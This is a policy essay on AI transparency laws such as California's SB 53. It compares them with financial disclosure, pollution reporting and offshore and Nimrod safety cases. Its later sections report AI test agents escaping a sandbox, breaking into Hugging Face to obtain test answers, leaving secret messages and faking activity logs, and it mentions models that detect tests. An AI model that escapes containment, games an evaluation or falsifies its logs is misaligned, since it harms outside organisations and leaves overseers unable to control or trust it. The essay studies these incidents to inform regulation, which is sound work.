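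The threat of lawsuits also seems to improve disclosure. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) compares the years when disclosing risk factors was voluntary with the years after the SEC required it. In the voluntary period, companies more likely to be sued listed more risks, updated them more and described them more readably. The gap narrowed under the mandate because companies at lower risk of being sued improved their disclosures.

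A company may also mislead investors by describing a past event as a possibility, for example by warning that hackers "could" steal its customers' data when they already have. Courts disagree about whether such warnings are misleading, and at least one federal appeals court has held that readers should not infer anything about the present from a risk-factor disclosure. A similar dispute could arise if an AI developer warned that its model "might" evade monitoring after staff had already seen it do so.

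### A comparable measure

Disclosure is most likely to reduce harm if readers can compare companies by a measure that is hard to improve without reducing the harm, if they can act on the comparison, and if somebody can catch false figures. AI transparency reports only partly meet these conditions.

AI developers have no common unit of catastrophic risk, whereas restaurant inspectors use one scale for every kitchen and water suppliers all test for the same contaminants. If one developer rates its model's biological risk "low" and another rates its own "moderate", the second may simply have stricter standards.

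Test results can be just as difficult to compare. If testers break one model's safeguards in three of 200 attempts and another's in ten of 5,000, the success rates are 1.5% and 0.2%, but the second model is not necessarily safer. The first model's testers may have been experts who spent an hour on each attempt, while the second model's testers may have run an automated program that tried the same few tricks.

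A government could prescribe a standard test, with the same tasks, tools and hours for every developer. Readers could then compare the results, but a developer could respond as the surgeons did and improve its score without making the model safer. For instance, it could train the model to refuse the particular questions in the test. Changing the questions regularly and keeping them secret would help. The toxic release figures suggest that the easiest thing to count may also be a poor guide to the danger. For example, a developer that blocked a million crude requests for weapons advice might still have failed to block a far more dangerous one.

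### Readers who can respond

Customers are unlikely to press AI developers very hard over catastrophic risk, unless they fear for their own data or reputation. Diners can lower their chance of falling ill by avoiding a dirty restaurant, but avoiding a dangerous AI model gives customers almost no protection, because an attacker can still use it against them. Some customers might even prefer such a model, since the ability to explain advanced chemistry is useful to chemists as well as terrorists.

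Investors have more reason to react, but they cannot lose more than they have invested. If a company worth $400 billion had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage this year, the expected damage would be $1 billion. The shareholders' expected loss would be at most $400 million, even if courts made the company pay everything it could. An insurer's loss is also capped, at the limit of its policy. Still, an insurer with $1 billion at stake might read a report more carefully than most investors, and it could charge more or refuse cover.

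Governments can do more because they buy AI systems, fund defences and write laws. Officials were among the most effective users of the toxic release figures, and the mortgage data had more effect because regulators considered them when a bank wanted to merge. Governments could similarly consider developers' reports before awarding large contracts.

Staff may be the best-informed readers of a developer's disclosures. Many can understand the technical details, and they can compare what their employer publishes with what they saw. Experienced AI researchers can also often find work elsewhere. The drinking water studies suggest that preparing a report may itself help a company find and fix problems, but this effect is probably smaller at developers that already tested their models thoroughly.

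Readers also need time to respond before a decision is made. California allows a developer to publish its transparency report on the day it releases a model. Customers can then still stop using the model and officials can still respond, but it is too late for anyone outside the company to use the report to argue for delaying the release.

### Catching false figures

Inspectors assign restaurant grades, so restaurants cannot simply invent them. Companies write their own financial accounts, but auditors check them and shareholders can sue over false statements. The toxic release figures had weaker checks, which made it easier to report reductions that had not happened.

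AI transparency reports are closer to the toxic release figures. In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties for misleading statements. Outsiders can repeat some tests on a released model, but they usually cannot test the version without safeguards or a model that only the company's staff use.

A poor test is harder to challenge than a false result. If a developer spends two hours looking for a dangerous ability and truthfully reports that it found nothing, the report is of little use. Readers could judge it better if the developer had to state who carried out the test, how long they spent, what tools they had and which dangers they did not examine. If the developer lied about any of these, its own records or staff could also disprove the claim.

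## Safety plans written by operators in hazardous industries

In several hazardous industries in Britain, including offshore oil, nuclear power and rail, an operator must argue that its system is safe enough, and somebody else must accept the argument before the system can run. Readers of a pollution report or an AI transparency report, by contrast, have to decide for themselves whether the risk is acceptable. Engineers call the operator's argument and its supporting evidence a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

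### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988, oil and gas leaked on Piper Alpha, a large production platform in the North Sea, and formed a vapour cloud that ignited. The disaster killed 165 workers and two rescuers (Pape, 1992, *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*). Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that every operator should have to submit a safety case to the regulator for each of its installations.

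By the end of 1992, Parliament had required operators of offshore installations to submit safety cases to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) explains that an operator had to demonstrate that it had adequate systems for managing safety and had reduced the risk of major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. After November 1995, nobody could legally run an installation in British waters unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

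### From hazard to inspection

A company planning a new gas platform starts by listing the major accidents that could happen there, such as a gas explosion, a collision with a ship or structural failure in a storm. The current rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), require the company to describe how its design deals with these accidents and to summarise the other designs it considered. The AI laws have no equivalent of the requirement to summarise other designs.

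For each accident, the company's engineers then estimate how likely it is and how well the controls would work. To take invented figures, records from similar equipment might suggest one serious gas leak every 50 years, or 0.02 a year. If one leak in 20 ignites, and the automatic shutdown valve fails one time in ten, the expected frequency of an uncontrolled fire is:

0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year, or one in 10,000 years

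A second valve with the same failure rate would reduce this to one in 100,000 years, but only if the two valves fail independently. If both rely on the same power cable, the second adds much less protection. The company would support the figures with maintenance records, test results and emergency drills, and a good reviewer would check whether the valves share a cable.

HSE's specialists examine the case and raise their concerns in formal notes. If a note is of the most serious kind, HSE will not accept the case until the operator has resolved the problem. By March 1995, HSE had issued 13 of these notes and 575 of the next most serious kind, and operators had resolved all but 43 of them. In a limited sample, about 10% of the notes led to tangible safety improvements, and the rest led to clearer explanations or more information.

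The improvements included six new mooring lines for a floating platform and better heat protection on the route to a drilling rig's lifeboats. The owner of another rig could not show that the risks to its crew were tolerable and had not committed to upgrading it. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. HSE kept the rig out of British waters without needing a rule against that type of rig.

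Acceptance also gives inspectors a plan for their visits. They check, for example, whether the operator has finished the work it promised and whether the installation's manager has trained for emergencies. Operators must thoroughly review a safety case at least every five years and send the regulator a summary, according to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The phrase "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, describes how far an operator must reduce a risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the test to a 1949 court case about a coal mine. The operator weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and must take a precaution unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even when the sacrifice exceeds the benefit. The operator, not HSE, has to show that a precaution is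 excessive.

Inspectors usually avoid this calculation by comparing the operator's controls with recognised good practice. For a new technology without established good practice, the operator should follow existing practice as far as it applies and then consider from first principles whether it can do more.

HSE also publishes guide figures for how much risk is tolerable at all. These are the figures in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*:

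| Risk of death to one person | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 a year, for a worker | Unacceptable, except for fairly exceptional groups |
| Above 1 in 10,000 a year, for a member of the public | Unacceptable |
| Below 1 in a million a year, for anyone | Broadly acceptable |

An activity whose risk falls between the upper and lower figures may continue if the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. HSE calls the figures guidelines, to be interpreted with common sense, and acknowledges that the upper limits rarely matter in practice because most industries have risks well below them. For example, the death rate in mining and quarrying, which included offshore oil and gas, was about 1 in 14,600 in 1999–2000.

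In a hypothetical case in the middle range, a new fire wall for a platform would cost £5 million and avert an expected 0.2 deaths over the platform's remaining life. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is 0.2 × £2 million = £400,000, so the wall costs 12.5 times its benefit.

Whether 12.5 is grossly disproportionate depends on the size of the risk. HSE has no formula, but some of its divisions start from a factor of up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high risks to the public. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* describes a factor above ten as unlikely even for an explosion that could kill 20 people. The company therefore has a reasonable argument for not building the wall.

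The argument is inconclusive because the estimate of 0.2 deaths could easily be wrong. If the wall would avert 0.3 deaths, the ratio would fall to 8.3. According to the checklist, some inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, in which case a ratio only slightly above the limit is not compelling evidence against a measure. The company also cannot use the calculation to justify an intolerable risk or to avoid relevant good practice.

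For rare disasters, the frequency matters more than anything else in the calculation. The checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, with an estimated frequency of one in 100,000 years. Preventing it over 25 years is worth £9,283 in 2003 prices, and the company might reasonably have to spend about ten times that, or £93,000. If the frequency were one in 1,000 years, the company might have to spend £9.3 million. An operator without reliable data on frequency could therefore justify almost any level of spending.

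The British system thus leaves the design mainly to the operator, within limits. It relies on a stated risk tolerance and on decades of records of how often valves stick, pipes leak and ships hit platforms. Some equipment must also meet fixed standards. For example, HSE objected to two drilling rigs because their devices for separating gas from drilling fluid fell short of UK standards, and the owners replaced or modified them.

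### Whether required plans reduce harm

HSE's 1995 evaluation compared the risks on 13 installations before and after the work their operators had planned. The expected number of deaths fell by roughly 70%, from four a year to about 1.2. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

The companies made these calculations themselves, and some of the work was unfinished, so the results do not show that fewer people died. HSE also cautioned that the safety case rules were only one cause. Companies had made many changes voluntarily after Piper Alpha, and some had modernised old platforms for commercial reasons. In a survey of managers, nine of 21 companies said the rules had directly influenced their systems for managing safety, and most of the others credited the Cullen report.

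By the end of 1995, the industry had spent an estimated £1.2–1.4 billion complying with the rules. Many managers found the process too bureaucratic but generally supported it. One said the rules had forced the company to return to first principles. Of 1,102 offshore workers surveyed, 72% felt more confident that somebody was managing the risks. But almost one in four thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, which suggests many had taken no part in writing one.

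Research on pollution plans offers a better comparison, because some places required plans and others did not. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied 14 US states that adopted laws in the 1990s requiring factories to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing toxic chemicals. She found that, among about 31,000 plants nationwide, those subject to the laws reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source.

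This supports Coglianese and Lazer's argument that a duty to plan can be enough where planning reveals changes that also save the company money. A factory that uses less solvent buys less and has less waste to dispose of. A safeguard against misuse of an AI model rarely pays for itself in this way. Bennear's data came from the self-reported Toxics Release Inventory, so some of the reported improvement could be inaccurate.

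Food producers also write hazard plans, but regulators often require a measurable result as well. US juice makers, for example, may choose how to treat their juice, but the treatment must reduce the most resistant dangerous germs to at most 1/100,000 of their original number. A laboratory can test a treatment by adding a known quantity of bacteria and counting the survivors, so an inspector does not have to rely on how convincing the plan sounds.

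### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, was supposed to identify this kind of danger.

The British government commissioned an independent inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In his executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

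Three organisations shared the work on the Nimrod's safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, analysed the hazards, and a team at the Ministry of Defence managed the project and completed it. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

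BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. At the handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and later classified the fire hazard as "tolerable" on an inadequate basis. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

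Haddon-Cave thought that the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have alerted the people responsible. A long record without a disaster had reassured them too much, since the design flaws had been present for much of that time. One flaw dated from about 1969, and later modifications had added to the danger.

The Nimrod aircraft's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* (London Review of Books). The engineers and crews who worked with the aircraft every day had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a wider culture of "paper safety". He listed documents too long to read, outside consultants who might never have seen the aircraft,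 minor hazards that got as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors who checked the process but not the substance.

These faults also appeared outside the armed forces. Lord Cullen, whose Piper Alpha report had led to safety cases becoming compulsory offshore, later led an inquiry into a fatal rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. Witnesses told him that rail companies relied too much on consultants, and that auditors checked the paperwork without asking whether the safety case was adequate.

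### The reply from defenders

In the same speech, Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable if people use them properly, and said they were here to stay. His review recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would start by looking for danger instead of assuming safety. It also recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write short, accessible documents themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

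Defenders can also argue that the Nimrod safety case failed because nobody did what the method requires, which was to read the hazard list, find out why so many entries were open and refuse to approve the safety case. The offshore regulator did much of this when it questioned operators' figures and withheld its acceptance. On this view, the accident mainly shows what happens without a competent and independent reviewer.

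This reply is persuasive, but it implies that requiring operators to write safety cases achieves little without strong outside review. In *The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on the System Safety mailing list, engineers warned that an explicit argument that a system is safe may also increase confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. A reviewer following a tidy argument may be less likely to think of a hazard that the author left out. Critics in the discussion concluded that safety cases increase the need for adversarial review.

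Diagrams can make this worse. Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, a chart that links a main claim to smaller claims and then to evidence. The chart helps readers find unsupported steps, but Haddon-Cave, who had seen charts several yards long, warned that their complexity gave false comfort. The top box usually states that the system is safe, so the author may also work backwards from that conclusion.

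There is less evidence for safety cases than their long history suggests. Habli, Hawkins and Alexander (2021), in *Safety Cases*, observe that proponents have relied on theory and plausible, common-sense arguments. They ask researchers to establish what safety cases are meant to achieve, how they achieve it, and what kind of study could show whether they do. All three specialize in the method, so they have reason to want it to succeed.

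### Safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers have begun to adapt safety cases to frontier AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* draws on three of their established features: a structured argument, an assessment of how much confidence the argument deserves, and updates throughout the system's life. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, describes safety cases as valuable because they explain what test results imply. Under the proposal, auditors would read a company's internal safety arguments as well as its raw scores.

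A safety case for biological misuse might begin with the claim that releasing a model will not raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack above a stated figure. The developer could support this by arguing that the model gives attackers little help, that its safeguards stop most of those it could help, and that staff would notice and block the rest. Each claim would need its own evidence, so a reader could see if the whole argument depended on, say, a filter that two people had tested for a week.

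This would be more informative than the summary California requires and closer to the model report under the EU's Code of Practice. But three things that make safety cases work offshore are largely missing in AI.

#### Failure rates

The platform's engineers could multiply 0.02 by 0.05 by 0.1 because they had records of leaks, fires and faulty valves. AI developers have no comparable records of attempted attacks, and their safeguards face people who adapt. A gas leak does not look for a way around the valve, but an attacker who fails can rephrase the request and try again. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts. Over 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is:

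1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

A safeguard that fails once in 100 attempts would still let a persistent attacker through 87% of the time. The attempts are also not independent, because if somebody publishes a method that works, the filter may fail for everyone who copies it until the developer fixes the filter.

Developers also lack an agreed limit on tolerable risk to compare their estimates with. For major industrial sites, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. The figure came from a group of industrial sites at Canvey Island, near London, where ministers had judged the risk remaining after improvements to be just tolerable.

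In the earlier hypothetical case, the unprotected model added 0.02 successful mass-casualty attacks a year. If each killed at least 50 people, that rate would be 100 times HSE's limit. Safeguards that stop 90% of misuse would cut it to 0.002 a year, which is still ten times the limit. HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid for very different types of risk, and a model used around the world is very different from a chemical plant. A government could choose a higher or lower figure for AI, but without a figure a reviewer cannot say whether 0.002 attacks a year is acceptable.

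#### A stable design

A platform may stand in the same place for 30 years with much the same equipment, so its operator can improve one safety case over decades. Even then, a modification can add a danger that the safety case misses, as the Nimrod's refuelling system did. An AI developer may replace its main model several times a year. It may also give an existing model new tools, more computing time or access to other companies' software, any of which can change what the model can do. A review every five years would be too infrequent, and a safety case that took as long to prepare as the Nimrod's would probably describe a model that had already been replaced.

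Engineers can also usually explain how a valve works and why it might fail. Developers understand much less about why a model behaves as it does, so they depend heavily on tests, which some models can detect. A developer can partly compensate by writing a safety case for a whole family of models and stating which changes would make it invalid. That would save work, but someone would still have to notice when one of those changes had occurred.

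#### An expert regulator

The offshore regulator assigns parts of each safety case to specialists in the relevant field, using published principles and templates described in HSE's *Safety Cases*. The specialists can compare one platform with dozens of others and with the industry's accident record. When they found a substandard gas separator, they could cite an existing standard and require the owner to meet it.

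A reviewer of AI safety cases would have only a few companies to compare and hardly any accepted standards to apply. Much of the expertise is inside the companies whose safety cases need checking. The same was true of the Nimrod, whose manufacturer knew far more than the officials who approved its work. A government would have to hire or train people who could tell when a developer had left a hazard unresolved, and give them access to the evidence behind the safety case.

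## What developers have published, and what the duties missed

SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish safety documents since 1 January 2026. Nobody has to accept these documents before a developer releases a model, whereas a regulator has to accept an offshore platform's safety case before the platform can run. The documents' value depends on what companies write and what readers can do with it. Most leading developers had published something similar before the law required it, so the law's effect is hard to isolate.

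### Frameworks, system cards and Risk Reports

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to rate the risks of new models in areas such as cybersecurity. A "high" rating means the company thinks a model could enable significant harm and needs extra safeguards. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity.

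OpenAI published a system card with GPT-5.3-Codex, describing the company's tests and its decision to release the model. It concluded that the model had not shown long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI has no definitive way to measure this ability. The company used proxy tests, which measure something related, and relied on internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, to confirm the result. Readers therefore have to trust OpenAI's staff that the tests support the conclusion.

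Anthropic's Risk Reports followed a narrower document, the Sabotage Risk Report. The company's earlier policy required it to explain in writing, for any model able to automate entry-level research, how the model might pursue harmful goals of its own and what Anthropic had done about this. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, the company promised to write a sabotage report on every later model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model could automate such research. On 10 February 2026 it published the "external-facing version" of its report on Opus 4.6, so readers had to rely on the company's choice of what to leave out.

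Two weeks later Anthropic introduced the broader Risk Reports. METR relied on extensive private data when it reviewed the August report's assessment of automated research. Readers without that data could hardly have checked the assessment themselves. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers, which makes it harder for managers to pick lenient ones.

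Anthropic has also published cases in which it failed to follow its own policy. In October 2024 it listed four:

- It finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks in one test without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it make several attempts.
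- It had not designed the tests in one area to provide the safety margin that the policy called for.

The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests to six months and made the policy more flexible. Such admissions help outsiders, and in 2024 they carried no specific penalty. Today a large developer that admitted breaking its framework could face a fine under SB 53, so the law may make companies less willing to publish their mistakes.

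### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies shortly before SB 53 took effect. It used 65 weighted criteria, which the researchers based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

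Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion. For example, if one company scored 60% on audits and 0% on risk tolerance, and another scored 0% on audits and 40% on risk tolerance, their averages with equal weights would be 30% and 20%, but the peer ceiling would be 50%.

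| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues' raw scores measure whether a company had written a commitment down, not whether the commitment was good or whether the company kept it. A careful developer with a short framework would score badly. Scoring also involved judgement, and Siméon Campos, a co-author of the paper, had helped write the proposal on which the criteria were based. The peer ceiling is a fairer comparison because it counts only commitments that at least one company has already made. Companies could triple the median score by adopting those commitments.

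Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. On loss of control, companies mainly described research they hoped to do. Most said they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", often without saying who would decide. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

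A later assessment by the Future of Life Institute covered nine companies and a broader range of safety practices. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July 2026 that, according to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. The two assessments used different methods, so their results do not show a trend. But the institute's finding does not suggest that a legal duty to publish a framework made companies commit more firmly.

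SB 53 gave developers little reason to strengthen their commitments, since it lets each company decide how strong they are. The clearest change in 2026 was to the legal status of the documents. Researchers could test whether the content also changed by grading the same companies again on the same 65 criteria. They could then compare companies covered by the act with those below its revenue threshold, much as Baker and colleagues compared water suppliers.

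At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early public accusation that a company had broken its own framework under the act. It pointed out that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity rating, to prevent them from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI had given GPT-5.3-Codex that rating but did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing it.

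OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the system card. OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model had high cybersecurity risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it had concluded GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The company said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

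Critics rejected both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that a company should clarify an unclear rule before a release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

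The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Nine months later, California sued OpenAI over the company's testing of models, under older and more general laws.

A court would have had to decide whose reading of the framework to accept. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project. But they also tend to resolve doubts about a penalty in favour of the accused, which would help OpenAI. The clarification in the system card created no new duty for OpenAI if it merely explained the framework, but if it materially changed the framework, the act gave OpenAI 30 days to publish and justify the change.

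Under OpenAI's reading, the court would also have needed to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, or at least whether the company's conclusion was sound. Judges enforcing a framework were supposed to avoid such technical questions. They can do so when a company has promised to run a certain test, but much less easily when it has promised to act once a model reaches a level that only the company's experts can assess.

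### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The models ran as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to California, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

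Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible, according to a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified itself as the source on 21 July.

Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also escaped from test environments, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* recounts. By September journalists were reporting that OpenAI's agents had entered an Australian government website. In November four nonprofit groups sought a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their lawyers at Platkin LLP wrote the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which says that developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds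 and finally thousands of such events. It cites a report that an Anthropic model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

### Why no report was due

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Nobody was hurt in the attack, and the known damage was far too small to qualify.

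The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that the attack met all the conditions for this kind. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or they might just have used every available means to complete the task. Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is that the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk, because stealing test answers is far from a catastrophe.

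The act also makes an exception for tests designed to provoke the deception. KQED took this exception to cover the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking within a closed environment, and there was no sign that it meant to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, since the act excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

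Evidence of deception emerged in late August, when METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This evidence makes the first condition look much easier to meet than it did in July. But if OpenAI discovered the incident by 21 July, a 15-day deadline would have passed on 5 August at the latest. Arnold and Llerena object that the act makes a report depend on facts that only an investigation can establish, although the purpose of a report is to start one.

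Even if SB 53 had applied, the public might have learned nothing from it. The company would have had to send the state an incident report with little more than a date and a short summary. The statute's text on CounselStack, a legal database, exempts such reports from the public records law. State officials may share these reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

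Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody has been harmed. They would also include unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. To limit the burden, a developer could send a brief notice first and the details later, or combine minor events in a periodic report. Some such arrangement seems necessary, because a state office could read 80 reports from one company in a year but probably not thousands from the whole industry. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the choices that will affect how well California's law works.

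### The attorneys general and the courts

State attorneys general could act without SB 53. On 3 August, fifteen of them, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI in a letter that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They asked it to preserve eleven categories of records, including any records of earlier intrusions and of staff concerns about test security. They also demanded that it protect whistleblowers and stop internal tests of advanced hacking until it could show that the tests were under control.

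The last demand involved a trade-off, because a long halt would have reduced the risk of another escape but left OpenAI and the readers of its reports with less evidence. A developer cannot report how dangerous a model is without testing it, and OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings depend on knowing how well its models can hack.

Alabama followed the letter with a subpoena. OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would give the authorities a technical report and publish its findings, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broad inquiry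 into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models. By then the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the whole industry, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state claims that the company broke the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. It wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

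According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions" about these incidents, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which cites the news site CyberScoop.

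OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's lawsuit singled out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

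### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August, before the subpoena and the lawsuit, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. The company had opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53 before Newsom signed it.

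A company could still monitor its models closely, find a serious intrusion and have no duty to tell anyone, unless lawmakers also changed the list of reportable incidents. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a duty to disclose hacks by AI agents.

Darren Kimura, who runs an AI software company, warned in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that the cost of monitoring could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but he accepted that the rules might both benefit OpenAI and be necessary. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Lawmakers could reduce the disadvantage to smaller competitors by applying the duty only to large frontier developers. Newsom later signed two bills on AI safeguards and an executive order on oversight.

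### What voluntary disclosure achieved

SB 53's defenders can point out that the act was written with catastrophes in mind, and the Hugging Face attack was not one. The Office of Emergency Services said the act was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident reportable. The public still learned far more than a confidential summary to the state would have revealed, because OpenAI gave outside investigators access and published their findings. Researchers and employees of rival companies could then discuss the incident publicly.

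An important purpose of the act was to gather evidence before a catastrophe, and near misses are some of the best evidence available. An escape from a test environment reveals something about both the model and the company's controls before anyone has died. A reporting duty that leaves out such an event fails at this purpose, even if it was written with worse events in mind.

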